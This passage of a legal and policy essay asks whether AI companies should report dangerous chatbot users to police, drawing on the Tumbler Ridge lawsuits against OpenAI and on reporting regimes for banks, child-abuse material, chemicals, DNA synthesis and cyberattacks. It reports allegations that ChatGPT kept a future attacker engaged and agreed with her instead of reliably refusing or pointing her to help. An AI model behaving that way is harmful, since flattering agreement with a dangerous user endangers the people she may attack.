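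| Negligent failure to warn | OpenAI did not tell users or the public about known risks | Whether a warning would have led someone to step in |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI promised to detect and refer threats, and did so carelessly | Whether police or the public relied on the promise |
| Negligent design | ChatGPT kept users engaged and agreed with them instead of reliably refusing | Whether a safer design was feasible |

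Stacey's suit makes three further claims, including wrongful death. The families also bring product liability claims, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). They say ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge Van Rootselaar or direct her to real-world help (Michigan Public, 2026).

Two of the claims in the table, negligent entrustment and aiding and abetting, look weak on the facts known so far. Negligent entrustment usually means giving something dangerous to a person you know is unfit to have it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the attack, although the suits dispute that the first ban was real. Aiding and abetting requires more than failing to stop someone. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had abetted an Islamic State attack by letting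 the group's supporters use their services.

The province wants to recover public money, including the cost of policing, health care, and demolishing and replacing the school. In earlier cases against tobacco and opioid companies, it relied on statutes written for the purpose, but it has none here. Governments often cannot recover the cost of public services through tort law. In 1986, a California appeals court refused to let a county recover the cost of policing anti-nuclear protests. Sharma suggests that the province calls its costs "extraordinary, non-recurring" to avoid this problem.

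All the plaintiffs must also show that a report would probably have prevented the deaths, which is the usual standard in a civil case. The province's complaint states that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Showing that a call could have prevented the deaths is easier than showing that it probably would have. OpenAI's lawyers will ask what one more police visit to the house would have changed.

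### When a company promises to look for threats

Negligent undertaking could matter more to other developers than *Tarasoff*, because it applies without a therapist or a special relationship. Under this doctrine, a person who has no duty to help but starts helping must take reasonable care. In a California case, a husband who could not reach his wife asked their hotel to check on her. A maintenance worker went to the room and reported that nobody was there. She was on the floor with a brain aneurysm, and earlier treatment would have reduced her injuries, according to Quimbee's *O'Malley v. Hospitality Staffing Solutions*. The worker could have refused to look, but an appeals court held that once he agreed, he had to look carefully (Lexplug's *O'Malley v. Hospitality Staffing Solutions LLC*). The court left a jury to decide exactly what he had agreed to do.

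Besides carelessness, the plaintiff generally has to show that the undertaking increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over somebody else's duty, or that someone relied on the help. The husband in the hotel case could argue that he would have driven over sooner if the worker had not told him the room was empty.

It is harder to find anyone who relied on OpenAI. The RCMP did not know that the company had reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, so its silence can hardly have reassured them about her. The dates are also a problem, because OpenAI announced that it might refer threats to the police in August 2025, two months after it had decided not to refer this one. That announcement fits better with the claim that OpenAI should have caught the second account.

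Future plaintiffs may have an easier time because OpenAI has since made specific promises to Canada about finding and referring dangerous users. If OpenAI handles the next case carelessly, police could argue that they relied on those promises. A rival that has promised nothing would be safer from this claim, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to avoid specific promises.

### OpenAI's defence and the rulings so far

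OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's policing, mental health care, gun laws and schools, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, September 2026). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. The location affects possible damages as well as convenience. The Canadian lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer explains in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the province's Family Compensation Act sharply limits what parents can recover when someone kills their child.

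The law on warnings is also less developed in Canada, where no court has decided whether a technology company must warn anyone about a dangerous user. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to reveal that a man planned to kill prostitutes in Vancouver, but it did not hold that the law required the psychiatrist to do so.

On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. They denied any duty to warn and argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The First Amendment argument is stronger against the claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar than against those about OpenAI not alerting the police, but it may fail against both. In 2025, early in a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as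 protected speech.

The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has not yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. On 3 December she ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, but Corley found that it had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). She was ruling on whether to seal documents, so another court could still conclude that the Act applies. But if other judges adopt her view, companies will find it much harder to claim that federal law stopped them from calling the police.

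Florida's attorney general has taken a different approach to OpenAI, focusing on what its chatbot does. The state sued in June, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and failed to warn users of its dangers. The attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation into a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, the attorney general wants a law with heavy fines for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Such a law might not penalize a company whose chatbot refused to help a gunman, even if the company then told nobody.

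### When the reported user sues

If the man in the specimen report about the Marlow warehouse was writing another crime story and police handcuffed him in front of his neighbours, he might sue Example AI for defamation. But an accurate quotation is not defamatory, and the report kept his words separate from the reviewers' opinion.

California further protects people who call the police. In *Hagberg v. California Federal Bank* (2004), a bank called the police about a customer's cheque that turned out to be genuine. The state's supreme court held that the customer could sue over the call only if she could prove malicious prosecution, which requires malice and a lack of probable cause. Since 2021, the protection has not covered reports that the caller knows are false or makes with reckless disregard for the truth. A reviewer who had read all 23 messages would be fairly safe, but a company that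 forwarded automated flags unread, knowing that nearly all of them were wrong, would be taking a bigger risk.

The man could also sue under the Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots. The company would have a defence if it relied in good faith on the emergency exception. If Corley's view prevails, the man would lose this claim. He would then have to rely on state privacy law or the company's promises, and its terms of service probably permit the report.

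Companies have less protection elsewhere. Canadian courts generally protect a report to the police only if the person making it acted without malice. In the EU, people whose data a company has handled unlawfully can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and the company must prove it was not responsible. American law gives companies a safe harbour for reports of child-abuse material but no general one for reports of violence.

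### Why a company might prefer not to look

A wrongly reported user will usually recover little or nothing, while the Tumbler Ridge families may seek more than a billion dollars. A company that cared only about lawsuits would therefore report far more people than it would under the harm rule. Suppose that staying silent about an attacker carries a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion, and each wrong report costs the company $1,000 on average in legal expenses. The company would expect to save money by reporting anyone whose chance of carrying out an attack exceeded about one in 10,000. The cut-off under the harm rule was one in 100, assuming a ratio of 1,000 and a 10% chance that a report would prevent the attack.

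The company's calculation does not include the chance that the police will prevent the attack. If the report is enough to defeat a lawsuit, it protects the company even if the police never read it.

This applies only to companies that already know about dangerous users. According to Legal Newsline, the families allege that OpenAI's leaders stayed silent because a report "would set a precedent" and oblige the company to report every similar user. In their lawyers' words, "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands" (Citizen Tribune's *OpenAI facing ‘waves’ of US lawsuits over Canada mass shooting*). Whatever OpenAI's motives were, a company that has not started scanning for such users could avoid the problem by never finding them.

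Lior expects courts to reject deliberate blindness now that the danger is well known. They may, but a court would first have to hold that a chatbot company must search its users' conversations, which goes well beyond *Tarasoff*. Her narrower proposal also leaves a gap, because a company could keep its automated flags and stop paying people to read them. In a wrongful death suit against Google, a father alleges that its systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son killed himself, and that Google never restricted the account. If nobody at Google read those flags, her narrower duty would not have arisen.

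The claims about design, by contrast, give a company a reason to monitor conversations. Without monitoring, it will find it harder to learn that its chatbot is helping people plan attacks, and it may still be liable for the help. It could try to limit both risks by studying conversations with the users' names removed. That would show the company what its chatbot gets wrong, but if a conversation described a planned shooting, the reviewer would have no name to give the police.

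## What bank reports and child-abuse reports show

Two industries already have the kind of duty that some people want for AI companies. Banks must report customers whose transactions may involve crime, and online platforms must report the sexual exploitation of children. Both laws punish firms for failing to report and largely protect them from lawsuits over the reports they make.

| | US banks | Canadian banks | US online platforms |
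|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime | Reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering, terrorist financing or sanctions evasion, whatever the amount | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual exploitation |
| Who receives it | FinCEN, part of the Treasury | FINTRAC, a federal agency | A non-profit clearinghouse |
| Protection from lawsuits | Very broad | For reports in good faith | Yes, except for malice or recklessness |
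| May the firm tell the customer? | No | Not in order to harm an investigation | No general ban |
| Penalty for silence | Fines, and prison for wilful failures | Fines, and prison for knowing failures | Fines of up to $1 million per failure |

### How a bank's report reaches the police

Most suspicious activity reports begin with a software alert. The software might flag a shop assistant whose account receives 40 transfers from strangers in a week and is empty the next day. An analyst at the bank then looks at what the customer earns, who sent the money and how the account was used before. Most alerts have an innocent explanation. If this one does not, the bank files a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) describing what happened, with names, dates and amounts. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. If the crime needs immediate attention, the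 bank must also phone the police.

FinCEN stores the reports it receives in a database and does not usually forward them to a particular officer. According to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 police, regulatory and security agencies can search the database with FinCEN's own tool. Investigators ran about 64 million searches in fiscal year 2025, most through their agencies' own systems. A typical report therefore has no effect until someone searches for a name or account number that appears in it.

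Canadian police cannot search FINTRAC's database in this way. Diab notes that the agency decides whether to pass information to them. In 2021–22 it received more than half a million suspicious transaction reports and made about 2,300 disclosures, although one disclosure can draw on many reports.

The ban on telling customers stops a money launderer from emptying the account before investigators arrive. It also stops an innocent customer from explaining. The customer has little hope of suing either, since a federal appeals court held in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999) that an American bank does not even have to show that it reported in good faith. (Another appeals court had taken a narrower view two years earlier.)

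### How many bank reports help anyone

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. In 1997 they filed about 81,000, though few businesses besides banks were required to file then.

Investigators value the data. FinCEN reports that about 39% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to a suspicious activity report or a cash report. Nearly 12% of the criminal investigations the Internal Revenue Service opened that year began with a filing from a bank or another firm.

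These percentages describe investigations, however. Anyone designing a new reporting system also needs to know what share of the *reports* are useful. FinCEN does not publish that, but its figures allow a rough estimate for the FBI. Across the five FBI programmes it lists, about 20,000 suspicious activity reports concerned someone under investigation, or 0.4% of the year's total. The share that help somebody must be higher, though it would have to be 25 times higher to reach 10%. Other agencies also use the database, and a report may matter only years later, when its subject turns up in another case.

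In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, published a survey of 19 of its members. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. They saw police follow up on a median of 4% of those reports. So out of 10,000 alerts, about 400 became reports and perhaps 16 led to a visible follow-up. Police probably use more than 4% of the reports, because they can use one without contacting the bank, and the institute wants lighter rules, which gives it a reason to publish a low figure.

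The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has better data on the reports that banks must also file for cash transactions of more than $10,000, even if nobody suspects anything. From 2014 to 2023 the police looked up only about 5.4% of these in FinCEN's database, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The Treasury set the threshold 52 years before the GAO's review and never adjusted it for inflation. Adjusting it would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year. Reports based on suspicion cannot be reduced so simply, because suspicion is not measured in dollars.

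Police agencies usually do not record which suspicious activity reports helped them. As GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) points out, FinCEN therefore cannot tell banks how effective their reports are.

### Why banks report too much

In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN, to settle US charges over its failure to stop money laundering. No regulator imposes penalties on that scale for reports that turn out to be worthless, so banks' compliance staff have good reason to report anything they might later have to explain. This habit is known as defensive filing.

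The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that when fines for failing to report are too high, banks also report transactions they find less suspicious. This makes it harder for the police to tell which ones the banks are really worried about.

Suppose the police have time to investigate 100 reports. If a bank files 200 reports, 50 of them about real criminals, police who choose reports at random will catch about 25 of those criminals. If fear of a large fine leads the bank to file 2,000 reports, these may include 60 real criminals, but the police will catch only about three. Better sorting can undo some of the damage, but only if something in the reports distinguishes the serious cases.

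Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. A government seems unlikely to charge a company for warning it about a possible murder, but without some penalty for useless reports, a company has little reason to withhold them.

A safe harbour makes this imbalance worse. In the earlier example of a developer that cared only about lawsuits, reducing the legal cost of a wrong report from $1,000 to $100 would lower the cut-off for reporting from a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack to one in 100,000. A safe harbour may still be worthwhile, because without one a company might fail to report a customer it has strong reason to suspect.

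American regulators have begun to tackle defensive filing. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that they need not file a report merely because a customer's cash transactions come close to $10,000. They also said that banks need not document every decision not to file. A bank that has to justify each of those decisions in writing may find it easier to report the customer. The guidance did not change the penalties for failing to report.

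These reports can harm customers even if the police never read them. A suspicious activity report is only a lead, and it does not require the bank to close the account. But a 2018 GAO review of banks near the Mexican border estimated that 80% had closed accounts over three years because of money-laundering risks, and past reports were among the most common reasons. The bank cannot tell the customer that a report led to the closure. The police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so that they can keep watching it, which is also an argument against automatically banning a dangerous chatbot user.

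FinCEN also runs a much smaller and faster channel, the Rapid Response Program, which asks foreign counterparts to help freeze money that victims of online fraud have sent to thieves. It received 392 referrals in fiscal 2025, covering about $363 million. Its partners froze half of that, and victims got back $95.5 million. These cases start with a known theft, so nobody has to guess whether a crime has happened.

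### What the CyberTipline receives

American platforms send their reports of child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. NCMEC tries to locate the user and passes each report to the police there, often in another country. Most reports passed on within the United States go to one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children, or to a federal agency.

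The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies filed any, and five of them accounted for more than three-quarters of the total. NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent. The total fell from 36.2 million in 2023, partly because Meta began to group copies of the same viral image into a single report, so a lower total does not necessarily mean less abuse.

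### Why police cannot tell which reports matter

For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at platforms and NCMEC. Estimates of the share of reports to the American task forces that led to an arrest ranged from 5% to 7.6%. Many interviewees thought that if the police investigated every report, more than 5% would reveal someone physically abusing a child.

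Officers cannot investigate every report, because a single task-force detective may be responsible for 2,000 a year. They also have trouble choosing which to investigate, because two reports may each describe one person uploading one image, with nothing to show that one of these people is abusing a child. One investigation into a single uploaded image led to five arrests, including a man who was selling his own son for abuse. Officers told the researchers that they looked for names they recognised, such as those of registered offenders or local teachers, and otherwise relied on experience.

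Companies often leave helpful information out of their reports. One officer kept receiving reports about accounts that hackers seemed to have taken over. The platform listed the dates of password changes but never said it suspected a hack, so he felt obliged to investigate the accounts' owners. Some company staff avoid sharing such suspicions because a mistaken one could damage a prosecution. Others share them but ask the police to check, and officers find those reports exceptionally useful. An employee at a company new to the system told the researchers, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think", and then asked whether that was right.

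US constitutional law makes that question harder to answer. Since the *Ackerman* decision treated NCMEC as an arm of the government, its staff have hesitated to tell companies what to look for or include in a report, because doing so might turn the companies into government agents too. A second appeals court held in 2021 that police need a warrant to open a reported file if nobody at the company has looked at it. The law required companies to keep the rest of the evidence for only 90 days, so they could delete it while officers waited for warrants.

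Congress fixed that last problem within weeks of the study. The REPORT Act of 2024 requires companies to preserve the material for a year. It also added online enticement and child sex trafficking to the reporting duty, and let NCMEC publish guidelines on recognising them.

### From images to conversations

When Congress added those two offences, it created something close to an experiment in compulsory reporting of conversations. To recognise enticement, someone usually has to read the messages and judge what the adult wanted and whether the other person was a child.

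Platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*. Enticement reports rose by 158% in a year to 1.4 million. Some were extremely serious, including more than 800 cases in which an offender had travelled to meet a child.

Many other reports were of little use. NCMEC complained of "consistency and quality issues" in nearly 1.2 million enticement and trafficking reports from Meta, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Police gave feedback on some of Snapchat's reports and considered more than 80% of those unusable. In *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*, Hughes (2026) reported an NCMEC executive's testimony that about two-thirds of the task forces had at one time refused Meta's tips because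 the quality was so poor.

Meta (2026) acknowledged in a letter to the Senate that the surge had made it harder for police to sort the reports, and described two changes. Its text-based reports now include at least 30 messages, in case one mentions the child's age. It also worked with NCMEC to create a category for less serious sexual messages, which NCMEC was supposed to keep out of the task forces' queues. A coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway, so the clearinghouse itself added to the reports police had to sort. Meta says fixing the error cut the number of reports without abuse images that reached the task forces by about 45%.

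### Reports from AI companies

Even matching files against known abuse images can produce reports that don't help the police. Amazon's AI division filed about 1.1 million reports in 2025 about matches it found in data for training AI models, not about its users. The reports gave the police no suspect and no location, and none of them produced results.

Amazon had set its software to accept loose matches to avoid missing anything. When people later reviewed the results, they confirmed 4,376 images and found that 99.6% of the reports were false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. A match with a known image is strong evidence only if the company sets a strict standard for matches.

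The reports also misled people outside the police. Amazon had ticked a box labelled "Generative AI" on its first 380,000 reports, so newspapers and the sponsors of a Senate bill took them as evidence of a huge number of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, pointed out that none of the reports involved an AI-generated image. For half a year, legislators considered new AI rules while badly overestimating the problem. She blamed Amazon for saying so little, and also NCMEC for a form with one box that could mean several things.

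Reports from other AI developers have also lacked important details. More than 90% of xAI's 135,000 reports in 2025 were unusable at first because they contained so little about the user, and xAI later resubmitted them with more detail. NCMEC also names Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, among the companies whose reports mostly failed to show where the offence took place. OpenAI is not on that list, although it filed about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025.

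Very few of these reports resemble a referral about a planned shooting. Apart from Amazon's, the AI-related reports in 2025 included more than 145,000 about people using AI on an existing abuse file and more than 30,000 about people who uploaded a file and asked for a new image. Only about 3,000 were about other uses, such as exploitative chats, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, though companies gave too little information to classify another 133,000. AI companies have much more practice reporting files than reporting what people write.

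The quality of reports improved once the complaints became public. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, published NCMEC's criticisms of eight companies and demanded answers. By August NCMEC had told him that all eight had made significant improvements. Amazon had begun having people check its matches on public web data before reporting them, and had retracted its false reports. Congress had not changed the law, which requires companies to report but lets them decide most of what a report contains.

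### The father and the photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his young son's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs ahead of a video appointment, and the doctor who saw them prescribed antibiotics. The father, whom Kashmir Hill called Mark in a 2022 *New York Times* article, had taken the pictures on a phone that automatically copied them to Google's servers. Two days later Google closed his account.

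Google's software flagged the photographs as apparent abuse, and a human reviewer agreed. The photographs were new, so Google could not have matched them with a known abuse image. Google reported Mark to NCMEC, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He tried to tell Mark but could not reach him, because Google had provided both Mark's email address and his phone service.

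Mark sent Google the police report that cleared him, but the company refused to restore his account. He lost more than a decade of photographs and contacts. Hill found a father in Houston with a very similar story. Google closed more than 270,000 accounts over child-abuse material in 2021, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of those people were in Mark's position.

The police handled this case well. They looked at the evidence, found an innocent explanation and closed the file without arresting anyone. But Google had punished Mark before the police began investigating, and it ignored their conclusion. The reviewer at Google could see the photographs but did not know about the doctor's appointment, much as a reviewer of a violent conversation cannot tell whether the user owns a gun.

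### What carries over to threats in a chat

Diab argues that neither reporting duty is a good model for chatbots, because an AI company has to interpret a threat. By contrast, software can compare a file with known abuse images, and a suspicious transfer leaves a record of who paid whom.

This contrast is a little too simple, because banks also guess at their customers' intentions, Google's reviewer misread a photograph, and platforms now have to interpret conversations under the REPORT Act. The Act's early results still support Diab. Reports multiplied as soon as the duty covered conversations, and the police could not use many of the reports.

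Warnings of attacks are also more urgent than bank reports. A suspicious activity report can sit in a database for years and still help to convict someone, but a warning about an attack on Friday is useless unless an officer reads it before then. Acting on it may mean sending police to somebody's door. The police could not handle nearly as many reports as banks file. Even 1% of the American bank total would be about 130 reports a day, compared with just over two a day from OpenAI worldwide in the third quarter of 2026.

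The bank model fits fraud much better. A user running a romance scam through a chatbot leaves messages, payment details and sometimes victims' names, which investigators can still use a month later. An AI company could report such a user much as a bank would, but it would also face the same temptation to report every customer who seemed slightly odd.

A database of threats would have some uses, such as letting police check it before they returned seized guns to a house like Van Rootselaar's. But it would also hold the private conversations of a great many people who never meant any harm. If it followed the banks' secrecy rules, those people would never learn they were in it. Mark at least received a letter from the police saying they had investigated him.

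## What rules for dangerous goods, cyberattacks and aviation show

An AI developer is more like a shop that sells hydrogen peroxide than like a bank. Most of the shop's customers want to bleach or disinfect something, but a very few want to make a bomb, and the seller has to guess from a short conversation which customers those are.

### Chemicals that can become explosives

European law tells that seller what to look for. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, ordinary customers cannot buy strong hydrogen peroxide and several other chemicals unless their country runs a licensing scheme. Others, such as acetone, stay on general sale. For both groups, sellers must report a transaction if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the chemical will go into an illegal explosive. The regulation tells them to watch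 for a customer who

- seems unclear about what the chemical is for;
- seems unfamiliar with that use, or cannot plausibly explain it;
- wants an unusual quantity, combination or concentration;
- will not prove their identity or address; or
- insists on an unusual way of paying, such as a large amount of cash.

A European chemical shop may refuse to sell to a suspicious customer, but it must still report the attempt. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar without telling anyone, and a shop that handled a suspicious customer that way would be breaking the law. The shop has 24 hours from the moment it considers the transaction suspicious to tell a national contact point, which must be reachable day and night. The report must give the shop's reasons and, if possible, the customer's identity.

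The 24-hour deadline starts only when a seller becomes suspicious, so the regulation also requires sellers and online marketplaces to have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious transactions. A similar requirement for chatbot companies in the United States could make them government agents under the Fourth Amendment.

It is hard to find out how well this works. When a member of parliament asked how many reports British sellers had made under the EU's earlier rules, the Home Office minister Sarah Newton (2017), in *Poisons*, declined to give numbers, citing operational security. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) found that accurate figures on suspicious transactions were rarely available in the EU. According to a summary by the European Parliament, member states said that reports had increased, but this is not very informative without the starting number.

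Attackers continued to obtain the chemicals. The Commission counted at least 195 deaths between November 2015 and May 2017 in attacks involving homemade explosives. About two-thirds of those deaths were in Paris, where gunmen killed most of the victims. Commission staff have been evaluating the current regulation, and a public consultation closed in June 2025.

Two cases show that a seller's tip can matter. In 2011 an American chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas who had already bought other ingredients for a bomb. He is serving a life sentence. In 2015 staff at a German DIY store reported a couple who had bought three litres of hydrogen peroxide under a false name. Police found a pipe bomb in their home and had a nearby cycling race cancelled. A court convicted the husband of weapons offences but could not establish that he had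 planned to attack the race.

Authorities can also overlook a warning when it is one name on a list. In December 2010 Norwegian customs sent the country's security service a list of people who had bought chemicals abroad. Anders Behring Breivik was on it because of a purchase worth about 120 kroner. The service did not investigate him in time, and the following July he killed 77 people.

A purchase is usually better evidence of harmful intent than a question. People ask chatbots about explosives for many reasons, but few of them go on to buy several litres of a chemical under a false name. A purchase also gives the police a physical item to look for. An AI company usually sees only the question. The European warning signs are still useful to it, particularly a customer's inability to explain the purpose, because a reviewer can see how a user answered when the chatbot asked. But customers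 who are shy or speak the language badly may also explain things poorly.

### DNA made to order

Laboratories can order DNA from a company by sending it a sequence written in the letters A, C, G and T. The company's software compares the sequence with the genes of dangerous viruses and bacteria and with genes for toxins. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so when the software finds a match, a biologist checks whether the matching gene could contribute to disease.

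If the concern remains, the company checks the customer. It may ask what the work is for, whether the institution exists, and whether its biosafety committee has approved the project. A vaccine laboratory can usually answer these questions in a day. If a customer cannot answer them, the company should refuse the order, and American guidance tells it to contact the FBI. Whether the authorities hear about an order with a worrying sequence therefore depends largely on the customer's answers.

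This method would have suited the case of the researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan bird flu experiments. Anthropic could have asked for evidence of biosafety approval before deciding whether to report the work, although a state weapons programme could probably produce that evidence too.

American guidance for DNA companies was voluntary from 2010 until a 2023 executive order tied screening to research funding, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. Even then, the rule affected companies only indirectly, through their customers. Laboratories with federal life-sciences funding could order only from companies that followed the government's framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department. Buyers without federal funding could still order from companies that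 didn't follow it.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking in a letter whether they had done so. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not tell either, according to the congressional news service Legis1 (2026). Separate rules do restrict who may possess the complete genetic material of certain viruses. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for compulsory screening and record keeping in an open letter, reproduced as HEAL Security's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis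 Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Britain published voluntary DNA screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. An EU law of that size usually takes well over a year to pass, and companies then get time to prepare, so DNA companies in Europe are probably not yet under an EU-wide duty to screen.

Most of the large suppliers screen anyway, under a protocol they agreed on among themselves. But in an FBI-approved test, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Because those companies had not noticed a customer to report, a reporting duty would have helped only if someone had also checked that their screening worked.

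### Cyberattacks, where the reporter is usually the victim

A company that tells the government it was hacked is usually exposing its own conduct to scrutiny. It may have ignored a security update or lost its customers' data, so it risks lawsuits, an investigation and a fall in its share price. An AI developer that reports a user for hacking somebody else risks less, unless its own model did much of the hacking.

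Victims of cyberattacks have often not reported them when reporting was voluntary. In 2022 the FBI secretly broke into the computers of Hive, a ransomware gang that locked its victims' files and demanded money. Agents could see whom the gang had attacked, and the FBI's director said in January 2023 that only about 20% of those victims had contacted law enforcement. Figures like this are rare because normally nobody can count the attacks that victims conceal.

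Uber actively concealed a 2016 breach in which hackers stole the data of some 57 million passengers and drivers. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at the company. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements. Its security chief, Joe Sullivan, was later convicted of obstructing the investigation and of concealing a felony.

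Attacks on the software supplier SolarWinds and the fuel company Colonial Pipeline helped persuade Congress to stop relying on voluntary reporting, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and finance. They will have to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

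None of this applies yet. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to the agency.

Many companies objected to the draft because they feared that its definition of an incident would flood the agency with minor reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Banks have had the same problem for decades. The agency can at least define an incident by its effects, such as a hospital losing access to its records, but a threat in a chat has had no effects yet.

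The EU already has two such duties. Its NIS2 directive applies to medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, and to some smaller ones. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable harm to others. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission was still sending formal warnings to 19 of them.

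Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents that affect those products. The same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply, and the final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. Reports go through a common platform to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. While the EU was debating the law, security researchers warned that a government collection of unfixed flaws would itself be worth stealing. The law lets the response team delay passing on a report in some cases, which reduces that danger but means other countries get the information later.

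### What confidentiality and limits on liability changed

All three laws are meant to reduce the legal risk of reporting. Under CIRCIA, nobody can base a lawsuit on the submission of a report, and the public cannot obtain the report through a freedom of information request. Under the two European laws, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability. These protections do not cover negligence that may have let the attacker in. A similar safe harbour for AI companies could protect a referral while leaving victims free to sue over what the chatbot told the attacker.

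The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack. Industry and federal officials have warned that companies would share less if the law lapsed (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts, and industry groups want it extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Three dozen business groups joined the appeal (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

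They may be right, but legal protection did not guarantee sharing even while the law was fully in force. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of technical signs of cyberattacks shared through the government's automated exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important contributor stopped taking part. Legal protection removes one reason to stay silent, but companies still need a reason to spend staff time on reports, and they may stop if they get nothing useful back.

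The cybersecurity agency has tried to make reports more useful with a form, introduced in November 2026, that records whether an incident involved malware, hacking, deception or an insider and describes the attacker's methods in a standard vocabulary that many security teams already use. The agency hopes to connect incidents that would otherwise look separate, according to a quote in Mascellino's account. An AI company reporting a hacker could fill in most of such a form without including any conversation. By contrast, the child-abuse clearinghouse's single "Generative AI" box misled legislators for half a year.

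### Pilots who report their own mistakes

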